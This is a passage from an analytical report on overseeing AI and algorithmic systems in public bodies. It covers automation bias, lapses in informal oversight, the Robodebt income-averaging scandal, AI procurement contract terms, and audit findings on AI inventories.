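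Better design may help too. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians worked with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which were deliberately wrong. Physicians who also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings by three other language models, scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9). The improvement came from giving reviewers a second opinion on each output, which most institutions don't provide, and it depends on the other models not making the same mistakes.

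Another reply is that review has purposes besides catching errors. For example, a claimant can explain an unusual situation to a caseworker, who can take it into account. Green largely accepts this and doesn't want to abolish review. Green proposes that an agency be required to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm in a high-stakes decision at all, include evidence that the planned review works, and get public approval before using the algorithm.

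The weakest part of Green's case is probably the claim about legitimacy. There are many experiments on whether reviewers catch errors, but much less evidence that governments would have rejected these systems without the promise of human review. Some might have deployed them with no review. Public approval also doesn't guarantee that a system is good, since voters may approve a harsh system aimed at people they distrust.

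Despite these replies, the benefits office still needs evidence that its reviewers can catch the system's errors, and it could get that evidence cheaply. Before the flags affect anyone, it could give its two reviewers a few hundred closed cases whose correct outcomes it already knows, with the same mix of correct and false flags as in real use and the same seven minutes for each case. If the reviewers clear only half of the false flags, the office will know before any claimant is affected that it would wrongly stop 850 payments.

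## Informal oversight and how it fails

A test on closed cases can show the benefits office that its reviewers miss half the false flags, but somebody then has to act on the result. When an institution first starts using AI, often nobody has that duty. Instead, a statistician looks over a colleague's model as a favour, or a manager rings a lawyer they trust. Informal oversight is review of this kind, which relies on goodwill, habit or personal contacts and has no written mandate or power to stop a system.

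### What informal oversight does well

Informal oversight is quick. A caseworker who notices that the system keeps flagging seasonal workers can ask an analyst to look at the problem that afternoon, while a formal panel might not meet until next quarter. It also draws on professional judgement. Someone who has handled seasonal workers' claims for 20 years knows how their income varies, even if no checklist mentions it. And it often has to come first, because people need some experience of what goes wrong before they can write sensible criteria for a panel.

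At the UK Ministry of Defence, some technical experts helped the Responsible AI Senior Officers alongside their main jobs. The ministry says this ad hoc support "worked well for select projects" and was "instrumental in early progress". The officers also saw value in dedicated teams, especially in large organisations with ambitious plans for AI. The ministry now favours working-level AI officers inside individual units, who report incidents and have a clear route to the senior officer. This is the ministry's assessment of itself, and it doesn't count the faults that part-time helpers caught or missed. Still, it is plausible that such helpers can review a few projects well but don't have time for many more.

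### How it breaks down

Informal arrangements can easily lapse when priorities change. Suppose analysts at a benefits office meet every month to discuss the cases its AI system flags. In budget season two of them cancel, and the following month nobody books a room. No rule required the meetings, so nothing prompts anyone to restart them.

Agencies also lose knowledge when staff leave. If the analyst who knows about the seasonal workers takes another job, the successor inherits the model without the warning. A reorganisation can remove a whole team's knowledge at once. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s AI office eliminates CTO directorate in pursuit of ‘efficiencies’* reports that it was unclear where the directorate's employees and responsibilities had gone. At the US Small Business Administration, the post of chief information officer changed hands several times early in the second Trump administration,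 according to FedScoop. Officials later told auditors that they were still updating the agency's AI policies. The turnover may not have caused the delay, but a new official can't continue a predecessor's informal check if it was never written down or passed on.

A third weakness is that each person assumes somebody else has checked. Suppose a reviewer who knows they are solely responsible would catch 80% of serious faults. The office instead asks three colleagues to check informally, and because each expects the others to be thorough, each catches only 40%. If their misses are independent, about 22% of the faults will get past all three (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), slightly more than the 20% the single reviewer would have missed, though the office would probably feel safer with three reviewers.

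Warnings can also reach people who have no obligation to act. A lawyer may agree over coffee that stopping payments because the system flagged a case looks unlawful, then do nothing because nobody has formally asked for advice and the system belongs to another team. The caseworker who raised the matter believes they have reported it. If neither of them writes anything down, the office can't later establish who knew, and a new manager can't tell whether the concern was resolved or forgotten.

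Informal exceptions become routine. The head of claims might let staff skip the phone call to the claimant during one busy week. If nobody complains, the same thing happens in the next busy week, and after a year new staff may never have learned that the call was part of the job. A waiver with an expiry date would force somebody to make the decision again.

### AI tools that nobody approved

Staff can also bring AI into an institution without asking. A caseworker with a backlog might paste a claimant's file into a chatbot on a personal account and ask for a summary. Because the office never proposed this use, nobody owns it or has assessed its impact. The claimant's records have also gone to a company that may have no contract with the office. If the summary leaves out a payslip and the caseworker stops the payment, an appeal tribunal will see the caseworker's reasons but won't learn that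 they relied on a chatbot's summary.

Managers often have some idea that this is happening. A team leader who notices that the summaries have become suspiciously neat, and decides not to ask why, has in effect approved the tool. The leader may have read a few summaries and found them good, but this informal review covers only the summaries the leader happened to see and doesn't show where the data went.

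Few published figures cover unapproved AI use in public bodies. GAO found that 11 US federal agencies reported 1,110 AI use cases in 2024, up from 571 in 2023, but official inventories include only the uses that an agency knows about and reports. Surveys may also miss unapproved use, because people who expect a reprimand have a reason to deny it.

An institution can get a rough idea of how much its staff use AI informally by comparing an anonymous survey with its network's records of visits to chatbot sites. Both are incomplete (the records miss personal phones), but a large difference between them and the inventory would suggest that staff are using tools it doesn't list. A flat ban could push more of this use onto personal phones. It would probably work better to offer an approved tool for harmless drafting and give staff a limited period to declare what they already use without punishment.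 The official who receives these declarations would have to decide whether each use may continue.

### The Pentagon's Responsible AI council

The US Department of Defense calls its approach to keeping AI systems safe and trustworthy "Responsible AI". According to a GAO report of 14 October 2026, the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office writes the guidance, and the military services and defence agencies (its "components") put it into practice. Because the work is spread across them, the components need a way to exchange information, and since May 2021 they have used the Responsible AI Working Council.

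The council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a news site's account of the GAO report, officials at the AI office acknowledged the lapse and blamed other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) adds that the competing work included a government-wide effort on AI risk management. Some of what displaced the meetings was therefore itself safety work. Informal oversight typically lapses this way, because people can have a good reason for missing each meeting.

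Officials from four components told GAO that during the gap they ran into problems that "would have benefited from collaboration". The Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior military officers, had trouble coordinating tasks from the department's 2022 plan for Responsible AI. The Air Force was building its own governance structure and struggled to find out how other components had built theirs. These losses are modest, and the evidence for them is what officials remembered when auditors asked. None of the published examples involves a system that harmed someone because the council wasn't meeting. Wasted effort is the loss one would expect, because the council was for sharing methods and had no power to stop a dangerous system.

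The council has met again since August 2025, but it still has no charter defining its responsibilities or meeting schedule. GAO concluded that it "is at risk of lapsing again". If a charter had required quarterly meetings, somebody would at least have had to explain the first missed one. The problem was not new, since an earlier GAO report had found that the department was still working on guidance defining responsibilities for its AI activities.

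Staffing was thin as well. A 2023 memo authorised ten Responsible AI posts in the AI office, including one for an AI ethicist. By February 2026 the office had filled three, as Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, also reports. Officials thought it unlikely that they would fill the rest during a reorganisation. In August 2025 the department had moved the whole AI office under the official in charge of research and engineering, whereas its head had previously reported directly to the deputy secretary. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 plan were unfinished. The department accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and deal with the shortage of staff, but EconoTimes reported later in October that both were still open. (GAO also surveyed ten of the department's AI use cases, with uneven results.)

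A charter would help with the meetings but couldn't guarantee there would be people to attend them. The Pentagon's weapons-testing office has a much firmer mandate than the AI council, because US law requires operational and live-fire testing of weapons. Yet in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30 and ended its contractor support within seven days, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. Hegseth's memo projected savings of $300 million a year. By February 2026 the office's oversight list included only 15 of the roughly 110 active programmes in one fast-track route. Formal oversight can therefore weaken too, but this cut took a signed order that auditors could find and Congress could question, while the AI council simply stopped meeting.

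### Robodebt and the arithmetic of averaging

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme, begun in 2015, to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. It applied one simple, fixed calculation to everybody and did not use machine learning, but its failures of oversight would have been the same with a more sophisticated system.

Australians on income support reported their earnings every fortnight, and their benefit depended on that fortnight's earnings. The tax office held only annual figures. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report by Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, describes how a debt-recovery scheme used both sets of figures. The scheme spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the scheme treated this as under-reporting and invited the person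 to prove otherwise. If they couldn't, it demanded the money back.

In a simplified example, a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight. The first A$100 of fortnightly earnings does not affect the payment, and every dollar above that reduces it by 50 cents. A woman works for the first half of the year, earning A$2,000 a fortnight and claiming nothing. She then loses her job, claims the benefit for the other 13 fortnights, and truthfully reports no earnings.

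| Each fortnight on benefit | What happened | What averaging implies |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due | A$500 | A$50 |
| Overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

She earned A$26,000 over the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The calculation therefore implies that she was overpaid A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, a debt of A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

Averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but many people on benefits have irregular work or are unemployed for only part of the year. It can also miss real overpayments. If the same woman had claimed during one of her working fortnights and reported half of her pay, her report would have matched the average, and the scheme would not have detected the overpayment.

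Peter Whiteford, a professor at the Australian National University, warned about Robodebt's income averaging in 2017. ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* quotes his reaction at the time: "they can't possibly have done that".

Like Robodebt, an older system compared tax and benefit records. It found about 300,000 discrepancies a year, and staff investigated roughly 20,000 of the riskiest by hand. At full scale, Robodebt could send about 20,000 notices a week. The government saved labour by leaving the investigating to recipients, some of whom had to look for payslips from as far back as 2010.

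### How the legal warnings got lost

The Department of Human Services ran the payments and designed the scheme, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy.

Human Services set out the scheme's main features in an internal minute in June 2014, which mentioned no legal obstacle. *Crude cruel and unlawful Robodebt Royal Commission findings*, an article in the Australian legal magazine LSJ, recounts that Social Services heard of the idea in October and sought its own legal advice. Before the end of the year, it was advised that averaging "did not accord with legislation".

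That advice should have been decisive, but Social Services left it as a draft. When the Royal Commission asked the department's lawyer Anne Pulford whether the department left unfavourable advice in draft form, she answered "Yes, Commissioner". The department also didn't give the advice to Human Services, according to the broadcaster SBS. Human Services consulted lawyers three times in 2015 but never asked them outright whether averaging was lawful.

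A weaker version of the warning reached Human Services in 2015, when Social Services raised concerns. The Royal Commission found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, knew by March that Social Services considered the averaging unlawful and that it was still part of the plan. Withnell was also central to drafting the proposal that went to ministers. According to NACC, the proposal mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. It was one of 51 from the social services portfolio for that year's budget, and a Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March 2015. Ministers on the committee could easily have assumed that the departments had resolved any legal questions.

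By the end of 2016, newspapers were running many stories about people disputing their debts. Human Services paused the scheme in January 2017 to fix problems with how it treated recipients, not to check whether it was lawful. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, began an inquiry. The Royal Commission found that, at a meeting on 16 January, Serena Wilson of Social Services did not tell the Ombudsman's staff that the 2014 advice existed.

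Social Services then obtained new advice that averaging was acceptable as a "last resort". Lawyers Weekly's *Compromised in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* notes that this advice cited no legislation or case law and plainly contradicted the earlier advice. The Royal Commission found that the lawyer who wrote it had been under pressure. The Ombudsman eventually received both pieces of advice, with a false explanation that the 2014 advice concerned a different proposal. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully, and the scheme resumed.

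Doubts continued inside Human Services. Mark Gladman, a deputy general counsel there, raised concerns in 2017, but InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice 'lame, unconvincing'* (2023) reports that no action followed. In 2018 the department's head raised the question of lawfulness with its chief counsel. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, found that aspects of the averaging did not comply with social security law, and the scheme ended shortly afterwards. Social Services had first received advice to that effect almost five years before the finding.

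### The cost, and the findings against officials

The government conceded in the Federal Court in November 2019 that a debt based on averaging was unlawful, and in May 2020 it promised to repay 470,000 debts. The next government put the number of victims at more than 500,000. In June 2021 a court approved a settlement worth A$1.87 billion, including A$751 million in repayments and the cancellation of the remaining debts. The 2015 budget had expected the scheme to bring in A$1.5 billion. By September 2019 it had recovered A$785 million and cost A$606 million to run, so it would have been a poor investment even if the debts had been valid. Canberra Daily's *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public* notes that people also linked the scheme to a number of suicides.

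A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023. In a sealed chapter, it referred six people to the anti-corruption commission, including Scott Morrison, who was minister for social services in early 2015 and later prime minister. The anti-corruption commission first declined to investigate. It reversed that decision in February 2025, after its inspector found that the commissioner should have stepped aside because of a close association with one of the six.

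In March 2026 NACC found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services officers while the departments prepared the 2015 proposal, and Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. NACC cleared the other four, including Morrison, who it concluded had relied on departmental advice. It did not refer anyone for prosecution, because key admissions made to its investigators can't be used in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence would not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. A separate public service inquiry had already led to fines and demotions in 2024, but nobody lost their job as a result.

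These findings do count as accountability in Bovens' sense, since officials had to explain themselves to bodies that could judge them. They came eleven years after the proposal and more than six after the scheme's legal basis collapsed. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* argues that fixing the system will take much more than this.

### Whether a readiness check would have stopped Robodebt

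Robodebt may be a poor argument for better oversight, because officials had a correct legal warning and some of them hid it. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) reports the commissioner's dismay at "dishonesty and collusion" to conceal the scheme's lack of legal foundation. People who are willing to mislead a Cabinet committee will presumably also give false answers on a readiness form.

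The events of 2017 support this objection. The Ombudsman was a formal body with legal powers, yet officials defeated its inquiry by withholding a document and then misdescribing it. The commissioner was equally disheartened that three other bodies, including the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, had failed to hinder the scheme. A readiness check that relied on the department's own account would have failed too.

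But the dishonesty in 2015 was easy because so little was compulsory. Nobody had to finish the draft advice, send it to the other department or attach it to the proposal. Withnell could keep the problem from ministers by leaving it out. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended rules for exactly these points:

- A budget proposal must state whether it needs a change in the law, and any legal advice on that question must go with it to other agencies and ministers.
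- Within three months, a department must either finalise draft advice or record why it won't.
- The two departments must disclose legal advice to each other where their work overlaps.
- Agency heads and staff must use their best endeavours to help the Ombudsman, who should keep a log of communications with them.

Under the first rule, hiding the advice would have meant removing a document that lawyers and officials in another department knew about. Some people would still do that, but it takes more nerve than staying silent, needs more people to go along with it, and leaves evidence. The government has since changed the budget process and dealings with the Ombudsman, and the NACC considers these changes sufficient to prevent this type of corrupt conduct from happening again. That seems optimistic. The commissioner thought the outcome would depend on the will of the government of the day,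 because it sets the culture of the public service.

The objection also overlooks that some of the people involved were less determined than others. Several officials had doubts, and an honest official who has to sign a statement that a scheme is lawful has a reason to ask for legal advice first. Officials with doubts can do more when a procedure requires their signature, because they can refuse to give it. Gladman had a concern but apparently no way to make anyone resolve it.

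Averaging was inaccurate as well as unlawful, and Human Services could have tested its accuracy even if nobody was honest about the law. It could have run the calculation on a few hundred closed cases for which staff already had the payslips. For every person like the woman in the example, the calculation would have produced a debt that the payslips disproved. A legal check alone might only have led ministers to ask parliament for a law that permitted averaging. The scheme would then have been lawful but would still have billed people for money they didn't owe.

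A readiness check might well have failed to stop Robodebt if the people running the scheme had controlled the check. It would have had a much better chance if outsiders had held the results and the legal advice, and if the scheme had needed their approval to start.

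## Accountability when a supplier provides the system

The department behind Robodebt could have tested its income averaging at any time because it owned the calculation. A benefits office that rents its flagging system may need the supplier's permission to test it, and may be unable to find out why the system flagged a claimant unless the supplier agrees to explain.

### Why the office still answers

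A public body normally keeps the legal power to stop a benefit, and the duty to give reasons, even when it pays a company to build a model, host it and answer the phones. Xavier writes that public responsibility "cannot be displaced onto vendors or technical subcontractors". The Court of Appeal took a similar view in *Bridges*, where the manufacturer had refused to release its training data.

A contract can shift some of the cost of errors to the supplier, for example by requiring it to reimburse the office if a software fault leads the office to stop payments wrongly. That protects the office's budget, but it doesn't explain why a claimant's payments stopped. The claimant appeals against the office, and the supplier owes the office only the explanations specified in the contract. If the office hasn't secured the evidence it needs, it may have nothing to give the tribunal.

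### What the contract has to secure

The office first needs test results on its own claimants, because even accurate figures from a supplier's tests elsewhere can mislead. The invented flagging system catches 75% of wrong claims and flags about 4% of correct ones. About two-thirds of its flags would be right in a region where 10% of claims are wrong, but only 15% are right at the benefits office, where 1% of claims are wrong. Without local results, the office can't explain how often it suspects people who have done nothing wrong and has no sound basis for changing the threshold.

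The office also needs logs that record, for each flag, the data the system used, the model version, the score and what the caseworker saw. Suppose a claimant appeals in June against a payment that the office stopped in March, and the supplier replaced the model in April. The new model may give a different answer for the same claim, so without a log nobody could reconstruct what happened, and the office could not find other claimants affected by the same fault. The EU AI Act's duty to keep logs covers only those under the public body's control, so a European office would still need a contract that gives it access to the rest.

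The supplier should give notice before it changes the model. If an update raised the number of false flags from 1,700 to 2,100 a month, overall accuracy would fall only from 95.5% to 94.5%, which the supplier might not think worth mentioning. But the office would wrongly suspect 400 more people every month. Without notice, its managers might attribute the extra flags to a rise in fraud, and they wouldn't know to ask for the old version back.

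Incident reports matter because other customers may discover a fault first. Another benefits office might find that the product misreads the payslips of people paid weekly. If the supplier doesn't have to tell its other customers, they will keep stopping payments because of the same fault, and each successful appeal will look like an isolated mistake.

Audit rights let the office, or an outside auditor, inspect the supplier's tests and records. Without them, the office can only repeat the supplier's assurances. The rights should extend to subcontractors, since the company that signed the contract may not hold the evidence.

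Data rights determine who may use a system's inputs and outputs. The US disaster agency, FEMA, bought a system that assesses damage to buildings from aerial images. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), officials couldn't share the results with federal and state partners because they hadn't obtained certain rights when they awarded the contract. A benefits office with the same problem might be unable to show a tribunal the output it had relied on.

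Finally, the office needs to be able to stop using the system if it proves wrong. The owner's authority to switch off the flags is of little use if the supplier holds the only usable copy of the case records, or if nobody at the office remembers how to select claims by hand. The contract should cover the export of data in a usable format and help with the transfer.

A supplier can agree to all of this and still be unable to deliver it. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a blog post for technology buyers, recommends checking that each promised right works before the purchase is final. The benefits office could pick a claim from the pilot and ask the supplier for the log for that claim. A supplier that takes three weeks to find it isn't ready, even if its model is good.

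### What US rules require of contracts

The US rules for buying AI are in memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), by OMB's director, Russell Vought. They apply to contracts from solicitations issued since 30 September 2025, and to extensions that agencies have agreed to since then on older contracts. They do not cover the intelligence agencies, national security systems or common commercial products that include some AI, such as a word processor.

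Where applicable, contracts must cover privacy, ownership of data and intellectual property, and protection against dependence on one supplier. They must permanently bar the supplier from using non-public agency data to train publicly or commercially available AI without the agency's explicit consent. For high-impact uses, they must also ensure compliance with the minimum safeguards in M-25-21.

The testing terms are the most useful for accountability. An agency must be able to evaluate the system regularly, for example every quarter, and the supplier must provide the access and time to do so. The agency must use its own test data, which should resemble real cases and be inaccessible to the supplier, so that the supplier can't tune the model to the test. If the supplier does the testing instead, the agency must ask for enough detail to verify or reproduce the results, where feasible.

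OMB is less firm about changes to the model. It encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before release, and that the supplier return to the old version if it doesn't. It also says agencies should "consider" requiring suppliers to notify them of new AI features. An agency could therefore follow the memorandum and still learn of an update from its caseworkers instead of the supplier.

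The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other federal agencies can use, has since filled some of these gaps for large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Its new contract clause took effect on 19 October 2026, though formal rulemaking has not yet happened. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the government can suspend use of a model "at any time" and run its own automated assessments. The clause also overrides conflicting terms of service, including those a user accepts by clicking a button, according to the law firm Wiley in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

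| What the public body needs | M-25-22 | GSA clause for language models |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on its own population | Required, with the agency's own data | Government may test the system as deployed |
| Logs | Not a listed term | For agents, a summary of the steps the system records |
| Notice of model changes | Encouraged for new features | Within seven days of identifying a change that makes the system materially worse |
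| Incident reports | Not a listed term | Within 72 hours for material violations of the clause |
| Audit rights | Access for independent evaluation | Supplier must demonstrate compliance |
| Data rights | Required | Supplier must delete government data at the end |
| A way to leave | Protection against lock-in required | Government may suspend use at any time |

Two of the GSA deadlines protect people less than they seem to. The seven-day deadline starts when the supplier identifies the change, as Zava points out, so a fault could affect people for months before then. A system can also treat people wrongly without violating the clause, in which case the 72-hour deadline wouldn't apply.

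### Thirteen acquisitions at four agencies

GAO's study gives some idea of how hard agencies found it to buy AI on good terms. Its auditors examined 13 acquisitions at GSA and the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs, analysed 44 contracts and agreements, and interviewed the officials responsible. GAO chose the 13 for variety, so the study can't establish how common each difficulty is. It also doesn't test whether M-25-22 works, because the agencies awarded all 44 between September 2018 and February 2025, before the memorandum existed.

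Officials described six kinds of problem: too few technical experts, uncertain rights over data, slow procurement, vague requirements, inadequate testing and unpredictable prices. These problems often made each other worse. At Veterans Affairs, for instance, the team buying a system to help assess benefit claims lacked technical expertise, so it struggled to set criteria for choosing a supplier.

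Several of the problems came from hurrying. The Defense Department first funded Maven, its targeting system, without well-defined requirements because it wanted the capability as soon as possible. Officials then found that they couldn't hold suppliers to their weekly deliverables. They are adding performance measures before awarding follow-on contracts. FEMA used an existing contract to buy a tool that helps communities plan for disasters, because a new contract would have missed its deadlines. Its terms gave FEMA no way to require testing after the award.

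The hurry is understandable. Leaders at Veterans Affairs told GAO that an ordinary contract can take two years to award, by which time the technology is no longer new. A better compromise is to test products under relatively small contracts before committing to larger ones, as Maven's officials later did with several suppliers.

Price affects accountability too, because an agency that has spent its budget on licences can't pay for tests. The Army rejected one supplier's proposal for targeting software in its new combat vehicles, which would have cost around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year across the fleet.

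OMB had told GSA to build an online repository where agencies could share tools and contract language, but none of the four agencies was systematically recording the lessons they had learned so they could share them there. Officials explained that their departments' policies didn't require them to, and GAO confirmed this.

Veterans Affairs had dropped a system for spotting signs of suicidal thoughts in survey responses, because it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the cost. It wrote down no lessons, although it had several other AI purchases related to suicide prevention. At FEMA, officials told the supplier of the damage system that the model struggled to distinguish between types of dwelling, but they didn't document this. FEMA then kept the supplier on for another 12 months, so colleagues using the same contract might never have heard about the weakness. (Homeland Security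 reported in February 2026 that FEMA had retired the system.)

Here too, oversight is informal, and the knowledge stays with whoever ran the purchase. Officials from all four agencies said they had to work out for themselves how to buy AI. The agencies accepted GAO's recommendation to make collecting lessons from these purchases a requirement, and Homeland Security planned to update its guidance by July 2026.

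### When the product runs on a general-purpose model

A company that builds a flagging system for benefits offices should be able to explain most of it. But many newer products run on a general-purpose model such as Claude or GPT, which an AI company trains for many uses. A second company, the integrator, builds the product around the model, and the public body decides what to use it for, so none of the three sees the whole system.

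| | Controls | Can know | Usually can't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | Training, usage policies, updates and retirement dates | How the model performs in the company's own tests | What the public body decides on the strength of an answer |
| Integrator | Instructions to the model, the records it can search, the choice of model | What the product sent to the model and what came back | Why the model gave that answer, or when it will next change |
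| Public body | The purpose, the staff and whether to continue | Whether the output was right and what happened to the person | What happened inside the product, unless the contract provides for it |

Suppose the benefits office uses such a product to summarise claimants' files, and a summary leaves out a payslip. The model may have omitted it, the integrator's software may have cut the file short, or a caseworker may have uploaded the wrong version. The office can't tell which without the integrator's logs, and each cause needs a different remedy. Even good logs have limits. GSA's clause describes the summary of an agent's steps as "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning".

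The AI company's usage policies also affect what the office can do. In March 2026, GSA drafted terms that would have let the government use AI systems "for any lawful Government purpose" and barred the systems from refusing requests because of a supplier's policies. The draft followed the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic" (Burr, *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*). GSA removed both provisions in June (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*).

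A private company's policy shouldn't quietly narrow what a public body does for the people it serves, but the company may know about dangers that the public body doesn't. To be accountable, the public body needs to know the policy before it depends on the model, and to be told when the policy changes. It should also plan for losing access to the model in a dispute that neither it nor the integrator can settle.

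The AI company also decides when a model retires. According to Zava, Anthropic told developers on 30 September 2026 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would retire on 30 November, 61 days later, and recommended a newer model. GSA's clause asks contractors to make reasonable efforts to provide the old and new models side by side for at least 30 days when a major version changes. But if another company controls the retirement date, the contractor only has to pass on the notice within five business days and do its best to provide the successor once it is available.

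An office that heard of the retirement on the fifth business day would have had 54 days to test the replacement. That is probably enough if it already has a few hundred closed cases with known outcomes and staff who can run the tests. Otherwise, in Zava's words, the evaluation window "is just a countdown". The office should keep its tests on its own systems or make them easy to move. OpenAI had scheduled its evaluation dashboard to shut down on the day the Claude model retired, so a buyer could have lost its testing tool while replacing its model.

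### How much a supplier should have to disclose

Suppliers have good reasons to resist wide disclosure. A model's design and training data may be worth far more than one public contract, and a document given to an agency can leak to a competitor. GSA's June draft partly addressed these concerns by exempting trade secrets from its documentation requirements, according to Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

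Disclosure can also weaken security. If the benefits office published the exact pattern that triggers a flag, people committing fraud could avoid it. For the same reason, governments keep their own tests secret from suppliers, as M-25-22 requires.

Logs, notices and audits also take staff time, which a small company may be unable to spare. Pullin and colleagues noted that the June draft could burden contractors with ensuring compliance by AI providers that had no contract with the government and might not know they were supporting a government contract. The final clause passes duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data. Bruce Andrews of the chipmaker Nvidia had argued for this, writing that obligations should follow "the data, not the model's authorship". This approach works well for privacy but less well for explaining errors, because a developer that never handles the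 data may be the only company that knows how it trained the model.

Strict terms may also drive good suppliers away. The US Defense Department can avoid most procurement rules by using "other transaction agreements", and in July 2025 it signed four with leading AI companies, each worth up to $200 million. GAO accepts that this flexibility may attract companies that don't usually work for the government, but has also found that such agreements risk reducing accountability and transparency.

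Under public law, a claimant's right to reasons doesn't depend on whether the office bought its software. A supplier may keep its secrets, but the office then can't use the product for decisions it would be unable to explain. This requires less disclosure than suppliers might fear, and they don't have to publish their models. The claimant needs the facts behind the decision and a chance to correct them, and the office needs logs and permission to test the product. An auditor or judge may sometimes need to look further, and can do so under a duty of confidentiality.

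That reply answers the concerns about trade secrets and security well but does not address cost. Public bodies should therefore ask for more terms when a system could do more harm. For a tool that drafts routine letters, data protection and a way to leave the contract may be enough, but a system that influences whether people keep their income needs all seven terms.

Even then, a single school or small hospital can't make a large AI company rewrite its contract. GSA can override a supplier's standard terms because it buys for so many agencies. Smaller institutions could buy through a central body that has already negotiated the terms. A school without access to such a body should not use the product in decisions about individual pupils.

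## Which gaps auditors find

An institution's policy may require an owner for every AI system, and its contracts may promise logs and test results, even though none of these exist in practice. Audit offices are among the few outsiders who can check. They are independent of the managers they examine, can usually demand documents, and publish most of what they find.

### What the auditors examined

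The most detailed audit is GAO's review of the IRS, the US tax agency. Between April 2024 and March 2026, GAO compared the IRS's AI inventories with federal and agency rules, looked for blank fields and contradictory dates, and interviewed officials about tools that seemed to be missing. It did not verify every entry, so it probably missed some mistakes. The Treasury's tax inspector general examined fewer systems, reporting on the IRS's chat services in June 2026 and on five AI use cases in September.

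For its October 2026 report on the Pentagon, GAO surveyed ten components, including the Army, the Navy and Cyber Command, and asked each about one use case. According to EconoTimes, the survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025. The use cases included automatic target recognition and agentic AI.

Virginia's legislative auditor, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission, reported on 13 October 2026 that the state government was "falling short" in preparing to use AI and to guard against its misuse (Scott, 2026, in *JLARC*).

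The Netherlands Court of Audit tested nine working algorithms against a fixed set of requirements in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms Used by the Dutch Government* (2022). For *Focus on AI in Central Government* (2024), it asked 70 organisations what AI they had, and they reported 433 systems. The UK's National Audit Office surveyed public bodies for *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024) and received 87 responses. The Australian National Audit Office examined one agency in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office* (2025).

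Audits of AI in poorer countries seem scarce. In 2025, Kenya's Auditor-General audited the information system behind the country's new public health insurance, which uses a means test to set what informal workers pay. The audit examined a large IT purchase, so it is only indirect evidence about AI.

### Systems missing from the inventory

GAO found that 62 entries in the IRS inventory of June 2025 had at least one problem. Over a quarter of the use cases had no stated benefit, and nearly a tenth lacked a status or a stage of development. If nobody has written down what a system is supposed to achieve, it is hard to tell later whether it has failed, though a blank field doesn't prove that the system is useless or dangerous.

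Some entries combined uses that should have been listed separately. The IRS had built a model to help select tax returns for research audits, and two other units later used it to choose returns for audits based on the risk of noncompliance. The IRS listed all three uses in one entry, which its officials said was correct because the uses had a similar goal. GAO disagreed because each unit deals with different taxpayers and may create different risks. GAO has the better argument, since with a single entry the IRS could assess the research use without ever checking whether the model treats taxpayers fairly when the other two units use it.

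Other systems were missing altogether. The IRS had omitted the AI, including biometric technology, that the company ID.me used to verify taxpayers' identities. Officials said they hadn't known the company was using AI. This mistake could easily recur, because contractors were involved in about 80% of the agency's use cases. As of May 2025, procurement staff had not reviewed the existing contracts for AI. They said a keyword search would miss some of it, because contracts tend to describe the result the agency wants rather than the technology.

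Late entries were also common. The IRS started 43 use cases before August 2022 but did not add them to its internal inventory until 2023 or later. Officials partly blamed changing federal definitions of what to include, which is fair. For example, agencies had to list every regression model, however simple, in 2023 but not in 2024.

Pentagon officials counted 378 AI use cases in February 2026 but told GAO that the real number was probably higher, according to EconoTimes.

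In Europe, auditors found that institutions hadn't published systems they knew about, whereas at the IRS some officials didn't know that some systems existed. Dutch organisations reported 433 systems to the Court of Audit, but only 5% of these were in the public algorithm register. In Britain, the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee complained in *Use of AI in Government* (2025) that departments had published only 33 records under the national transparency standard by January 2025. An institution can still govern a system it knows about but hasn't published, but the people affected can't see that the system exists.

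### Owners who lack control

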